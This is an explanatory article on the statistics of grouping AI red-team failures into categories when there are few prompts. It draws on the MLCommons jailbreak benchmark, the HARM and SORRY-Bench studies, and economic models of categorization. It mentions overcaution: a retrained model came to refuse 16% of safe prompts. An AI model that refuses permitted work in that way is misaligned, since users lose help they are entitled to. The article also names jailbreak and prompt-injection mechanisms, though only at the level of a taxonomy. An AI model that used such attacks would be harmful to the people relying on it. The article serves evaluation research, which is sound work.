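# How finely to group AI failures when red-team observations are few

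## Red-team results and the categories used to sort them

In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately probe an AI system to make it produce harmful or forbidden output. Red teams usually sort the failures they find into categories and compute a failure rate for each, which developers and auditors then read as an estimate of risk. Broad categories contain plenty of observations but may average together failures that behave quite differently, and narrowing them to failures that resemble one another leaves few observations in each.

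Suppose a red team tests a system with 24 prompts in one category, such as privacy violations, and the system fails on two. How many of the next 1,000 prompts of the same kind would it fail on?

Scaling up gives 83 failures, but 24 prompts pin the rate down only loosely. The Wilson interval, a 95% range for a proportion that holds up well in small samples, runs from 2.3% to 25.8%. On that evidence the underlying rate could plausibly produce anything from 23 failures in the next 1,000 to 258. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which errs on the side of caution, is wider still, from 1.0% to 27.0%. With p for the observed share (2/24), n for the number of prompts and z = 1.96, the two ends of the Wilson interval are

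[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The range is so wide because 24 yes-or-no results rule out very little. A system that fails on a quarter of such prompts would show two or fewer failures in about 4% of samples this size, and one that fails on only 3% would show two or more in about 16%. The two systems would call for different responses, but the team's data cannot firmly exclude either. A single result also makes a large difference, since one more failure would have raised the observed rate to 12.5% and one fewer would have lowered it to 4.2%. More data would narrow the range slowly, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. Twenty failures in 240 prompts, the same observed rate, would give a range of 5.5% to 12.5%.

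The choice of formula also matters at this size. The standard interval, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, runs here from −2.7% to 19.4%, but a failure rate can't be negative. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that builds an interval by resampling the observed results. The software that accompanies the paper reports no statistics below 15 items, so splitting a category of 24 in half would leave both halves too small.

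### Where the observations come from

Red-team data come from human exercises, automated attackers and fixed benchmarks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 published exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 on automation. It finds that the instructions vary along thirteen dimensions, including length, the harm they name, whether they include examples, and how much time or how many queries the attacker gets. Some organisers ask for any bad behaviour, while others name a single risk area and divide it into subcategories before testing begins.

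In a human red-teaming exercise, participants get an objective, rules about what not to do, and often some suggested topics or strategies. Sessions last from thirty minutes to two weeks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes a typical small exercise at Sapienza University of Rome, in which 48 master's students had two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English text. Their nine tasks included drawing out biased statements and getting the model to reveal a hidden word. Of the 1,364 conversations they produced, 185 (13.6%) were successful.

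An automated attacker is a language model, usually one with an assigned role ("expert red-teamer") and a goal. In the common design, it writes a prompt, receives a score for the target's response, revises the prompt and tries again. Some developers divide this work among several models, and some fine-tune the attacking model instead of refining its prompts. Automation makes it easy to run many attacks, and Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 in one set of simulations. But successive attempts revise earlier ones, so a thousand attempts may contain far fewer than a thousand separate ideas.

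A fixed benchmark gives every system the same prepared prompts. The main example here is the jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) started from 264 plain harmful requests, which they call seed prompts, with 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They sent each seed to eight systems unchanged, then sent versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Some systems already fail on the plain requests, so comparing the two sets of results shows how much the rewriting added to the failure rate.

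MLCommons selected the seed prompts by running about 12,000 candidates on twelve systems and keeping those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Within each kind of harm, it ranked the remaining prompts by how many systems had answered safely and kept the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24, preferring requests that were short, clear and easy to rewrite. This is a sensible way to find prompts where a jailbreak can turn a safe response into an unsafe one, but the seeds are not a random sample, as Maple and colleagues say.

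Sources also differ in what they include in the denominator. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets of prompt injection, a related type of attack in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Two of the datasets came from public competitions that kept every entry, including failures, and only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. This is lower than the 13.6% in Rome because the targets and tasks were different, and probably also because the organisers counted attempts differently.

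### What a judge decides

Computing a failure rate requires deciding which responses count as failures. People can do this for a few hundred responses, but for thousands the judge is generally another language model or a group of models, checked against a smaller set that humans have labelled (859 responses in the MLCommons case).

The MLCommons judge first looks for a refusal, then checks whether the response is in code or an unusual format and decodes it if necessary. It then scores the response from 0 to 2 on legitimization (how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable) and enablement (how much practical help it gives the user). For nine of the eleven kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. A response that condemns a crime at length can therefore still be a violation if it goes on to give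 usable instructions. The final verdict is a yes or no without a confidence level, and it sometimes flags acceptable responses or misses violations.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge scores as having produced a violating response:

attack success rate = violating responses under attack / all evaluated responses under attack.

A success rate is easy to calculate, but deciding which attempts count as successes is harder. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the rates that the inventors of particular jailbreaks had published, and one reason they give is that the field has no common definition of success. In some studies an attack succeeds if the model does not openly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. A vague, useless reply counts as a success under the loosest definition and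 a failure under the strictest. Two studies that both report 20% may therefore have counted different events, and no choice of categories afterwards will make their rates comparable.

### Sorting by harm and sorting by mechanism

A failure can be described in at least two ways, by the harm the output could do and by how the attacker obtained it. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper that treated these as independent dimensions, since one technique can lead to many harms and many techniques can lead to the same harm. Hazard categories group failures by harm, such as privacy violation or violent crime, while attack categories group attempts by mechanism, such as role-play or encoding.

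Sorting by hazard and sorting by mechanism serve different needs. In the MLCommons vocabulary, risk combines how likely a harmful outcome is with how severe it would be, and severity depends mostly on the hazard. Someone deciding whether to release a system will therefore want rates by hazard, while an engineer who has to repair it will care more about the mechanism. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) object to sorting by harm alone because it puts quite different manipulations under one label, so nobody can tell which defence failed.

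The working group's own taxonomy, which the benchmark uses, sorts single prompts by mechanism at three nested levels: 4 families, 8 categories and 17 leaves, which are the finest mechanisms. The categories include role-play and templates, direct override patterns, encoding tricks, and wrappers that place a request inside a structured format. To build the taxonomy, the group searched the literature from 2015 to 2025 and lists that practitioners maintain. They drafted a tree from the top down, then revised it from the bottom up against real attacks.

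They stopped when no branch needed splitting or merging, every leaf had at least one documented example, and every collected attack fitted exactly one leaf. They also wanted a tree of manageable size whose distinctions made sense to practitioners. These rules are reasonable for a classification, but none of them concerns failure rates. Two attacks in the same leaf may therefore succeed at very different rates, and attacks in different leaves may succeed about equally often. A leaf also needs only one documented example, which is far too few to estimate its rate.

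Each cell pairs one hazard with one mechanism and is the finest category for which anyone wants a rate. The 11 hazards and 17 mechanisms make 187 cells, so the 264 seed prompts average about 1.4 per cell.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Seed prompts per group | Effect of one more failure on the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | 1 | 264 | 0.4 points |
| Hazard | 11 | 24 | 4.2 points |
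| Hazard × attack family | 44 | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Hazard × attack category | 88 | 3 | 33.3 points |
| Hazard × finest mechanism | 187 | about 1.4 | 50 or 100 points |

MLCommons has more attack prompts than the table suggests, because it rewrites each seed with several attacks. But each hazard still has only 24 distinct harmful requests, and a request that gets past a system in one rewriting may well do so in another. Coverage is worse than the table suggests. The benchmark implements twelve attacks, each assigned to one of the 17 leaf mechanisms, and the published analysis leaves one attack out. The remaining eleven can cover at most eleven mechanisms, so at least six mechanisms, and with them 66 of the 187 cells, have no results.

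Other groups have cut the same territory differently. The taxonomy of Giarrusso and colleagues also has three levels, but with seven families at the top and 31 techniques below them. They assembled it from earlier classifications and refined it on what the students in Rome actually tried. Damianakis and Psounis went about it the other way round. They started from the properties of language models that an injected instruction can exploit and derived six classes, which they divide into techniques and sub-techniques, and only afterwards compared the scheme with recorded attacks. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakRadar*, have a single level: they collected 17 attack methods and sorted them into six categories by how the attacker produces the prompt, for instance by hand, by obfuscation or through feedback from a model. (Those 17 are particular methods, and the match with the 17 MLCommons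 mechanisms is a coincidence.)

So the number of categories depends partly on the method and partly on how the builders handle attacks that combine mechanisms. MLCommons files each attack under its dominant mechanism and sets aside prompts that have none. Giarrusso and colleagues let a conversation carry several labels, and most of theirs do, so the counts for the seven families add up to 2,296 across 1,364 conversations. Damianakis and Psounis likewise found that attacks usually combine several techniques. Using a single label gives categories that don't overlap and counts that add up to the total, but it leaves out some of what attackers do. Allowing several labels avoids that omission, but the same failure then appears in several rates, so it would be a mistake to treat those rates as separate pieces of evidence.

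### What the ordinary estimate assumes

Every interval given above for the 24 prompts assumes that the results are independent draws from a constant mix of inputs. Independence means that, once the underlying rate is known, the outcome on one prompt gives no information about the outcome on another. A constant mix means that the next 1,000 prompts come from the same source as the first 24, in the same proportions, and are run on the same system. We call this the stable-environment assumption.

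The assumption of a constant success rate within a category can fail even when the counts are correct. Suppose a category contains two mechanisms, one that succeeds 1% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time, and the red team tried them equally often. The average is 10.5%. If nine in ten later attempts use the second mechanism, the average rises to 18.1%, though the system has not changed. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because the same seeds recur under several attacks and automated prompts are derived from one another. This dependence usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives, so the interval of 2.3% to 25.8% is probably too narrow.

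When cells have few observations, a team can compute a direct estimate for each cell from that cell's observations alone, or a pooled estimate, which combines several cells into one rate and uses that rate for each of them. There are four main views on what the team should do.

- Use a few broad categories, because a steady average over many observations will usually be closer to the truth than a noisy rate from two or three.
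- Use fine categories, because a broad average can hide the one mechanism or hazard on which the system is weak.
- Keep the fine categories but share data between them by partial pooling, a weighted compromise between direct and pooled estimates that leans further towards the pooled one where data are few.
- Distrust category averages at any level, because an attacker chooses inputs in response to what works, and past averages then say little about the next attempt.

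## The case for a few broad categories

If a category mixes different kinds of prompt, its failure rate will be off for most of them, however many prompts it contains. Statisticians call this error bias. The failure rate of a narrow category would change if the team ran the test again, and its variance measures how much. Merging categories lowers the variance and adds bias, and splitting them does the opposite. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025) start from this bias-variance trade-off in *Categorization in Games*, their account of how players in a game group the situations they have seen before.

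The case for broad categories is that, at the sample sizes red teams usually have, variance causes more error than bias. One average that is a few points off for every kind of prompt can predict better than eleven separate averages that are each off by more.

### How wide the best category is

In *Optimal categorization*, the economist Mohlin (2014) works out the trade-off for categories in general. Someone sees one feature of an object, x, and has to predict another, y. She has divided the possible values of x into categories, with each value in exactly one. For a new object, she predicts the average y of the past objects in its category. The best set of categories is the one with the smallest expected prediction error.

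Mohlin writes about prediction in general, but red-teaming fits the set-up well. Here x is what a team can tell about a prompt before running it, such as the hazard it concerns and the mechanism it uses, and y is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average y in a category is then its failure rate.

In Mohlin's model, the best category around a given x is wider when y varies more among objects with the same x, because noisy outcomes take more observations to average out. It is narrower when the average y changes more from one x to another, because a wide category would then mix objects that behave differently. It is also narrower when the database is larger or that value of x comes up often, because a narrow category can then still contain enough past objects for a steady average. *Optimal Categorization* (Mohlin, 2009), the working paper that preceded the article, describes the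 same trade-off in terms of the number of categories, where using more of them makes each one more homogeneous but leaves it with a smaller sample.

So the best categories needn't all be equally fine. A team with 300 role-play prompts and nine encoded ones might do well to split the role-play prompts into several categories and keep the encoded ones in one.

Jehiel and Mohlin turn the idea into a rule that sets a minimum amount of data per category. Any situation that players have met often enough to reach the minimum gets its own category. Players group each remaining situation with the ones they consider most similar until the group reaches the minimum. A group may stay below it only if adding anything more would join completely dissimilar situations. This process determines the number of categories. Jehiel and Mohlin offer the rule as a description of how players form beliefs and leave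 the minimum as a free parameter, so a red team that wanted to follow the rule would have to choose a value.

### The break-even sample size

That number is easy to derive when each of K cells has m independent observations. The outcome variance, s², is the variance of a single yes-or-no result within a cell, averaged over the cells. The between-category variance, t², measures how much the true failure rates differ between cells. The team wants the smallest mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the true rate, averaged over cells and over repetitions of the test. This error equals the squared bias plus the variance.

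A direct estimate has no bias, and its variance is the outcome variance divided by the number of observations:

error of direct estimates = s²/m.

A pooled estimate averages all Km observations, so its variance is only s²/(Km). Its bias in any one cell is the distance between that cell's true rate and the average true rate of the K cells. Squared and averaged over the cells, this distance comes to t²(1 − 1/K). (If t² describes the wider population of cells from which these K come, the K cells lie slightly closer to their own average than to the population's, and the factor 1 − 1/K corrects for that.) Hence

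error of the pooled estimate = t²(1 − 1/K) + s²/(Km).

Splitting wins when s²/m is smaller than t²(1 − 1/K) + s²/(Km). Subtracting s²/(Km) from both sides gives

(s²/m)(1 − 1/K) < t²(1 − 1/K).

The factor 1 − 1/K cancels, and what remains is

m > s²/t².

The ratio s²/t² is the break-even sample size, the number of observations per cell above which direct estimates have lower average error than a pooled one. Consistent with Mohlin's results, noisier outcomes raise this threshold, larger differences between cells lower it, and more data help a team pass it. The threshold does not depend on the number of cells, so twenty cells of two observations each are no better a case for splitting than five cells of two, if the cells differ from one another to the same degree.

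For yes-or-no results, the outcome variance is s² = μ(1 − μ) − t², where μ is the mean failure rate and t is the standard deviation between cells, so a team needs only those two values. The table shows three invented cases. Its last two columns give the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for eleven cells of 24 prompts each, the layout of the MLCommons seed prompts.

| Mean failure rate | Standard deviation between cells | s²/t² | Break-even per cell | Typical error, direct | Typical error, pooled |
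|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 0.0875/0.0025 | 35 | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 0.08/0.01 | 8 | 5.8 points | 9.7 points |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 0.009875/0.000025 | 395 | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |

If the hazards' true rates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, most lie between 5% and 15%. Even with differences that large, 24 prompts per hazard are too few to estimate separate rates, and a team would do better on average to report one rate for all eleven. If the standard deviation is 10 points, separate hazard rates are clearly better, but dividing each hazard by attack family leaves six seed prompts per cell. The break-even is eight if the cells within a hazard differ by as much as the hazards do.

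Pooling when the cells differ a lot costs more here than splitting when they differ little. At a mean rate of 10%, the wrong choice costs 0.9 points of typical error if the standard deviation is 5 points and 3.9 points if it is 10. A team that has no idea how much its cells differ therefore can't treat pooling as the safe default, at least for failures this common. (The rule also compares only the two pure strategies, and partial pooling can have a lower error than either.)

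### Why rare failures need broader groups

When failures are rare, a cell needs far more observations before its own rate is worth using. At a mean rate of 1% and a standard deviation of half a percentage point, it needs 395, which is more than all 264 MLCommons seed prompts combined. A cell of 24 prompts with a true rate of 1% would show no failures in about 79% of tests and a rate of at least 4.2% in the rest, so its direct estimate would never be close to the true rate.

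Rarer failures favour broader categories because the differences between cells shrink faster than the outcome variance. The outcome variance is low when failures are rare, since nearly every result is the same, and by Mohlin's argument this alone would favour narrow categories. But when the failure rate falls from 10% to 1% and the differences between cells fall from 5 points to half a point, the outcome variance falls by a factor of about nine and the between-category variance by a factor of 100.

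The number of failures per cell is roughly what matters in both cases. If c is the standard deviation between cells divided by the mean rate, the expected number of failures in a cell at the break-even is about 1/c², as long as failures are uncommon. When the standard deviation is half the mean, the break-even is about four failures per cell. Collecting that many takes about 35 prompts at a failure rate of 10% and about 395 at a rate of 1%. A team could use this as a rough check before deciding how many prompts to run.

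The lesson depends on the cells' failure rates falling roughly in proportion. If one cell in 26 fails 26% of the time and the others never fail, the mean rate is again 1%, but the standard deviation is now 5 points and the break-even is only three observations per cell. Rare failures need broad groups if they are rare in every cell, but when a few cells produce nearly all of them, broad groups hide the weak spots the team is looking for.

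Reaching the break-even sample size in each of the 187 combinations of hazard and finest mechanism would take about 1,500 prompts if the threshold is eight per combination, about 6,500 if it is 35, and about 74,000 if it is 395. An automated attacker can produce thousands of prompts, but they would not be independent, and the derivation requires independent prompts.

### Fewer categories for the sake of agreement

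Daskalova and Vriend (2020), in *Categorization and Coordination*, examine when people are better off with fewer categories even though using more would be no extra burden. The working-paper version shows that coarse categories can be best for prediction when outcomes are partly random and past experience is limited, which is the case the break-even rule describes. Daskalova and Vriend also find that wanting to match other people's predictions can favour coarse categories in a random environment, but not in a deterministic one.

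A developer and an outside auditor who test the same system separately are in a similar position. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% for each of eleven hazards and each party runs its own 24 prompts per hazard. Their figures for a given hazard will differ with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so they could easily argue over a gap that comes from chance. Their overall rates, on 264 prompts each, will differ with a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. But if one hazard had a much higher failure rate than the others, both parties could agree on an overall rate that was too low for that hazard.

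### Categories found in the results

So far the categories have been labels that someone attaches to prompts in advance. In *Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning, and Endogenous Categorization*, Peski asks how a person should make predictions when she starts with no labels. She faces an endless supply of objects and properties, predicts whether a given object has a given property, and learns the right answer after each prediction. Peski assumes that the environment is symmetric, meaning that before seeing any data, the person has no reason to treat one object or one property differently from another. One of his examples is a public competition for which Netflix released customers' film ratings, replacing the names of customers and films with random numbers. There may be two kinds of customer who like two kinds of film, but a contestant can learn this only from the ratings.

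Peski constructs a procedure that sorts objects into a few large categories, chosen to make outcomes within each as uniform as possible, and predicts from the category. He proves that for any symmetric probability distribution behind the data, the procedure's predictions match, in the long run, those of an ideal reasoner who knows the distribution. Large categories help prevent overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data so closely that predictions get worse. A new object is easier to place when a category has many members to compare it with, and averaging over more observations improves predictions from a noisy category.

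In red-teaming, the objects could be prompts and the properties could be failures of particular systems. MLCommons had such a table when it ran about 12,000 candidate prompts on twelve systems. Peski's procedure would group prompts that made the same systems fail, whatever harm they concerned. His result therefore supports using a few categories derived from the test data, which may not match a short list of hazard headings.

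Peski's proof gives less support to a team with very few observations, because it concerns the long run, and Peski accepts that a shortage of data can cause a temporary bias. Symmetry is also a strong assumption for a red team. The team knows before testing that an encoded request and a role-play request work differently, and assuming symmetry would mean ignoring that.

Peski's result that categories grow as observations come in is probably compatible with Mohlin's result that the best categories shrink as the database grows. Peski's categories grow by taking in new objects, and they can do that even if each one comes to cover a narrower range of a feature, which is the sense in which Mohlin's shrink.

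### When the number of categories is limited

Fryer and Jackson (2008), in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, derive broad categories without assuming a shortage of data. Their decision-maker sorts experiences into a fixed number of categories, fewer than there are types of experience, and judges each new case by the average of its category. The best sorting minimises the total distance between the experiences and their category averages.

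In their main example, an employer has dealt with 90 white workers and ten black workers. Half of each group has high skills and half has low skills. The employer has only three categories for these four types, so two types must share one. If the two types of white worker share, each of the 90 is half a unit from the category's average, for a total error of 45. Grouping low-skilled workers of both races gives an error of 9. Grouping the ten black workers gives only 5, because so few people are affected. The arrangement with the least error therefore sorts white workers by skill and black workers only by race. An employer who uses it will underrate a highly skilled black applicant, even if the employer isn't hostile and can see the applicant's qualifications.

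The general rule for a pair of types with n₁ and n₂ members, differing on h attributes, is that merging them costs an amount proportional to

h × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂).

Grouping two types together does little harm when they are similar or when at least one of them is small, so infrequent types tend to end up together. The grouping depends on the size of each type. Fryer and Jackson (2003), in *Categorical Cognition*, an earlier version, point out that if highly skilled black workers outnumbered low-skilled white ones, it would make sense to group the low-skilled workers together instead.

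This tendency has exceptions. Fryer and Jackson's proof that a minority is always sorted more coarsely requires strict conditions, one of which is that there are close to seven-eighths as many categories as types. In one of their examples, raising the number of objects of one type from 70 to 90, with everything else unchanged, rearranges the best categories and leaves that type slightly further from its category's average (0.712 units instead of 0.696). A red team that ran extra prompts of one kind and then redrew its categories could likewise end up describing that kind less well.

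Fryer and Jackson's model also responds to more data differently from the break-even rule. If every type becomes ten times as numerous, the model's best categories stay the same, because the limit is on the number of categories. Under the break-even rule, the same increase may well justify splitting. The fixed limit suits an executive summary with room for five headline rates, and the break-even rule suits the team calculating them. A team that has plenty of data but still publishes five rates is saving space, and can't cite sampling noise as the reason.

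### The cost to rare types

The employer example suggests the objection that broad categories do the most harm to the types that are already least visible. The average error can be low even when the error for a small group is large, because that group contributes few observations to the average. In red-team data, a type may be rare only because the attack is new or the instructions didn't mention it. Its rarity in the test is no evidence that it will be rare in use or do little harm.

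Pooling equal-sized cells can also lower a team's average error while making the estimate worse for the hazard that most needs attention. Suppose again that there are eleven hazards with 24 prompts each, where ten have true failure rates of about 10% and one has a rate of 20%. The pooled rate will be near 10.9%, about nine points too low for the worst hazard. With sampling noise included, the typical error of the pooled rate for that hazard is 9.3 points, compared with 8.2 for its direct estimate, and the pooled rate will nearly always be too low.

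A defender of broad categories can reply that the team doesn't know which hazard is the weak one, and that a table of direct estimates is a poor way to find out. Suppose all eleven hazards have a true failure rate of 10%. With 24 prompts each, there is still a 62% chance that at least one will show five or more failures, an observed rate of 21% or higher. A team that always repaired the worst-looking hazard would often be working on one no worse than the others.

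This reply works well when the only reason to single out a hazard is its observed rate in a small sample. It is much weaker when the team had reason before the test to expect a difference, for example because the attack bypasses a filter that stops the others. Such a cell should stay separate even if it has few observations, and Jehiel and Mohlin's rule allows this by letting a category fall short of the minimum when its members are unlike everything else. A red team can also collect more cases of the rare type, which Fryer and Jackson's employer cannot do. Where that is practical, it is better than either merging the cell or trusting three results.

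### What the argument assumes

Like the intervals for the 24 prompts, the derivation assumes independent observations and a stable environment. If attackers move towards whatever works, neither pooling nor splitting corrects the resulting error in the past average.

The rule also assumes that the goal is to minimize average squared error. This measure gives a ten-point error 100 times the weight of a one-point error, treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and here counts every cell equally. People deciding on a release may care far more about underestimating one severe hazard than about overestimating several mild ones. For them, s²/t² is the wrong break-even point, and a fine category can be worth keeping with fewer observations than the rule requires.

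The case for broad categories is strongest when the cells in each category have similar failure rates. Suppose ten cells have rates around 4% and ten have rates around 16%, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each set. Estimating each cell's rate from its own observations is more accurate than using one pooled rate for all twenty once there are about 22 observations per cell. If each set has its own pooled rate, the separate cell estimates are more accurate only above 95 observations per cell in the low set and 335 in the high one. Two observations per cell are enough to make the two group rates more accurate, on average, than a single overall rate.

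A few well-chosen groups can therefore beat both one overall rate and twenty separate ones over a wide range of sample sizes, but the team has to know which cells belong together. If it sorts cells by their observed rates in the same small sample, it will place many of them by luck. If it uses an existing taxonomy, it depends on headings drawn up for other purposes.

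## The case for fine-grained categories

A borrowed category name can also hide gaps in what a red team tested. A failure rate for self-harm averages over whatever self-harm prompts the team wrote, so if nearly all of them concern suicide, the rate mostly measures failures on suicide prompts. People who favour fine categories partly want to prevent this. They also believe narrow categories make a risk easier to estimate, show developers what to repair, and help testers find failures.

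### What goes untested under a broad heading

In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined one such heading, the self-harm category in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset with 14 harm categories. They relabelled all 148 of its test prompts against a much finer list of behaviours, using keyword matching and manual review. Most fell under a few behaviours, such as suicide. Emotional harm was nearly absent, and many kinds of physical harm and risky behaviour seldom appeared.

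They blame the practice of writing prompts first and adding labels afterwards. Their system, HARM, starts with the labels. It divides eight broad categories into 71 parts, then 274, and finally 2,255 short descriptors, most of which they drew up with GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote questions for sampled descriptors, and the program adjusted the sampling as it went to keep the spread even. This produced 128,766 questions, about 10,000 of them on self-harm.

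However, the value of even coverage depends on the quality of the list. HARM's self-harm list has about 90 descriptors, and some are near duplicates. "Burning oneself" and "self-inflicted burns" are separate entries, so burns get roughly twice the attention of a behaviour that appears once.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance across whole topics. They sorted the prompts of ten earlier datasets into 44 fine categories and found fewer than a third as many prompts about self-harm as about fraud. Prompts about personal data and crimes against animals were also scarce. They split broad headings such as "illegal activities" partly because the law differs between countries, and partly because developers may want to allow some of what a heading covers (legal advice, for instance) and forbid the rest.

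The benchmark has ten prompts in each of its 44 categories. Of more than 50 models from 2024 and earlier, most answered requests for legal advice, and all but a few refused most requests for harassment. A single average over those two categories would hide this difference.

However, ten prompts per category are too few for a usable failure rate. Two failures in ten give a Wilson interval from 5.7% to 51.0%. Xie and colleagues also rewrite every prompt in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translations and codes. This brings each category to 210 prompts, but they still contain only ten distinct requests.

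HARM avoids the problem by using fine categories to choose questions and broad ones to organise the results. Zhang and colleagues ran 24,250 of their questions, about eleven per descriptor, on six models and reported average safety scores for the eight broad categories. Separating the two uses seems to me the right lesson from the coverage studies, if only because nothing in them requires a separate rate for each narrow type. But an evenly spread test gives unusual behaviours more weight than they would have in ordinary use, so its averages still need careful reading.

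### Splitting a scenario into steps

A different argument for detail comes from risk modelling. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed, and how much harm follows. Experts estimate many of these quantities because data are scarce.

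An expert asked whether a state-backed attacker will gain access to a network must judge many things at once. Questions about individual steps are easier to answer, and the answers show which step holds the attacker back and therefore where a defence would help most. Narrow steps are also easier to match with benchmarks, because most benchmarks test narrow abilities.

Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate each component and the components capture all the ways AI affects the step. They avoid adding a step that success doesn't require, one that counts an earlier obstacle again, or one whose outcome would change the attack's path. They also leave a step whole if choosing particular components would add more error than letting the expert consider every route together. This typically happens when there are data on the outcome of a step but none on the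 mechanisms behind it.

Red teams are often in exactly that position. Suppose an attack has to pass an input filter, get a substantive answer and obtain usable help. Of 24 prompts, 12 pass the filter, four of those get a substantive answer, and two of the answers are usable. Multiplying the steps gives

12/24 × 4/12 × 2/4 = 2/24,

which is the rate the team already had, with the same uncertainty. The team has learned where attacks stop, and that is useful, but it needs other data on at least one step to improve the estimate. It might, for example, have tested the same filter on prompts about other hazards.

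If experts supply the probabilities, their errors can compound. An expert who overestimates the probability of each of four steps by 20% will roughly double the overall estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. A detailed model will miss some real routes to harm, experts may picture different mechanisms when they answer the same narrow question, and the work can become prohibitively expensive. Their cyber attack example has 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, and they model only a selection.

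Steps also differ from categories. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply, whereas categories such as role-play and encoding are alternatives, and an overall rate averages over them. The argument therefore gives a team good reason to record how each attack worked or where it stopped, but much less reason to calculate a separate rate for every mechanism from a handful of attempts.

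### Unequal harm and the needs of repair

Two kinds of failure can be equally common but differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts at each of two hazards, one mild and one severe, and the system fails on 5% of each. If each mild failure does one unit of harm and each severe failure does 100, the total is 5,050 units. Removing either every mild failure or every severe failure would cut the combined failure rate to 2.5%, but the first repair would leave 5,000 units of harm and the second only 50.

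This is a good reason to keep the hazards apart, but it doesn't by itself require estimating a separate rate for each. A team with few data can apply the pooled 5% to both hazards and multiply by each one's severity. This shortcut works if the true rates are close, but if they are 8% for the severe hazard and 2% for the mild one, it gives 5,050 units of harm when the true figure is 8,020. As with rare types, the better remedy is usually to run more prompts on the severe hazard.

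Software engineers made a similar case for singling out severe failures long before red teams tested language models. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries some from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, mostly criticize the method, but they consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they otherwise first appear in use, when it is too late. They also value it for debugging, because if nearly every input in a class fails, what those inputs have in common helps locate the fault.

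Engineers repairing an AI system also need to know more than its overall score. In HARM's tests, the models Vicuna-7B and Beaver-7B scored almost the same on overall safety (77.7 and 77.5 out of 100), but Vicuna did better on crime (82.4 against 76.7) and worse on privacy (68.0 against 74.4). Eight broad categories were enough to show these differences in a comparison that used thousands of questions.

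Zhang and colleagues then retrained a third model, Zephyr-7B-beta, to make it safer. They collected 3,808 questions on which its answers scored below 3 on a five-point safety scale, had GPT-3.5-turbo write better answers, and added these to about 62,000 existing training examples. The retrained model was safer on HARM's questions and on two outside datasets, including BeaverTails. It also became overcautious, refusing 16.0% of a set of safe prompts, up from 2.8%.

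So the repair used specific failures, as advocates of fine categories would expect, but not a failure rate for any narrow category. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with a repair based on the same number of failures from a coarser list. The improvement on outside datasets suggests that one repair can help with several narrow categories. If so, engineers may need good examples of each weakness more than they need precise boundaries between categories.

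### Finding failures by dividing the inputs

Dividing the inputs into classes might also help a red team find failures it would otherwise miss. Software testers have debated for decades whether this kind of partition testing works better than random testing, which ignores the classes and draws from all possible inputs. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews the debate and compares the two methods mainly by their chance of finding at least one failure.

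If a share r of all inputs fails, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If the tester instead runs n₁ tests in a class with failure rate r₁ and n₂ in a class with failure rate r₂, the probability is

1 − (1 − r₁)^n₁ × (1 − r₂)^n₂,

with a further factor for each further class.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible prompts, 900 in plain text and 100 encoded, and the system fails on ten of them. The team can run 20 tests. The table shows the team's chance of finding at least one failure.

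| Where the ten failing prompts are | 20 at random | 10 plain, 10 encoded | 18 plain, 2 encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the encoded prompts | 18.2% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Nine plain, one encoded | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| All among the plain prompts | 18.2% | 10.6% | 18.2% |

Taking ten prompts from each class gives encoded prompts five times their usual share of the tests. This more than triples the chance of success if the failures are in encoded prompts, but cuts it by about two-fifths if they are all in plain text. If the failure rate is the same in both classes, dividing the prompts this way does not change that chance.

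Duran and Ntafos (1984) found by simulation that partition testing was only slightly better than random testing. Many testers had expected a large advantage, because partition testing uses knowledge of the program and random testing uses almost none. The simulation used 25 or 50 classes, with one test in each. Every class had a 2% chance of failing almost always, and otherwise failed less than 5% of the time. In their account of the simulation, Hamlet and Taylor say that 32 random tests would do as well as 25 tests spread over the classes.

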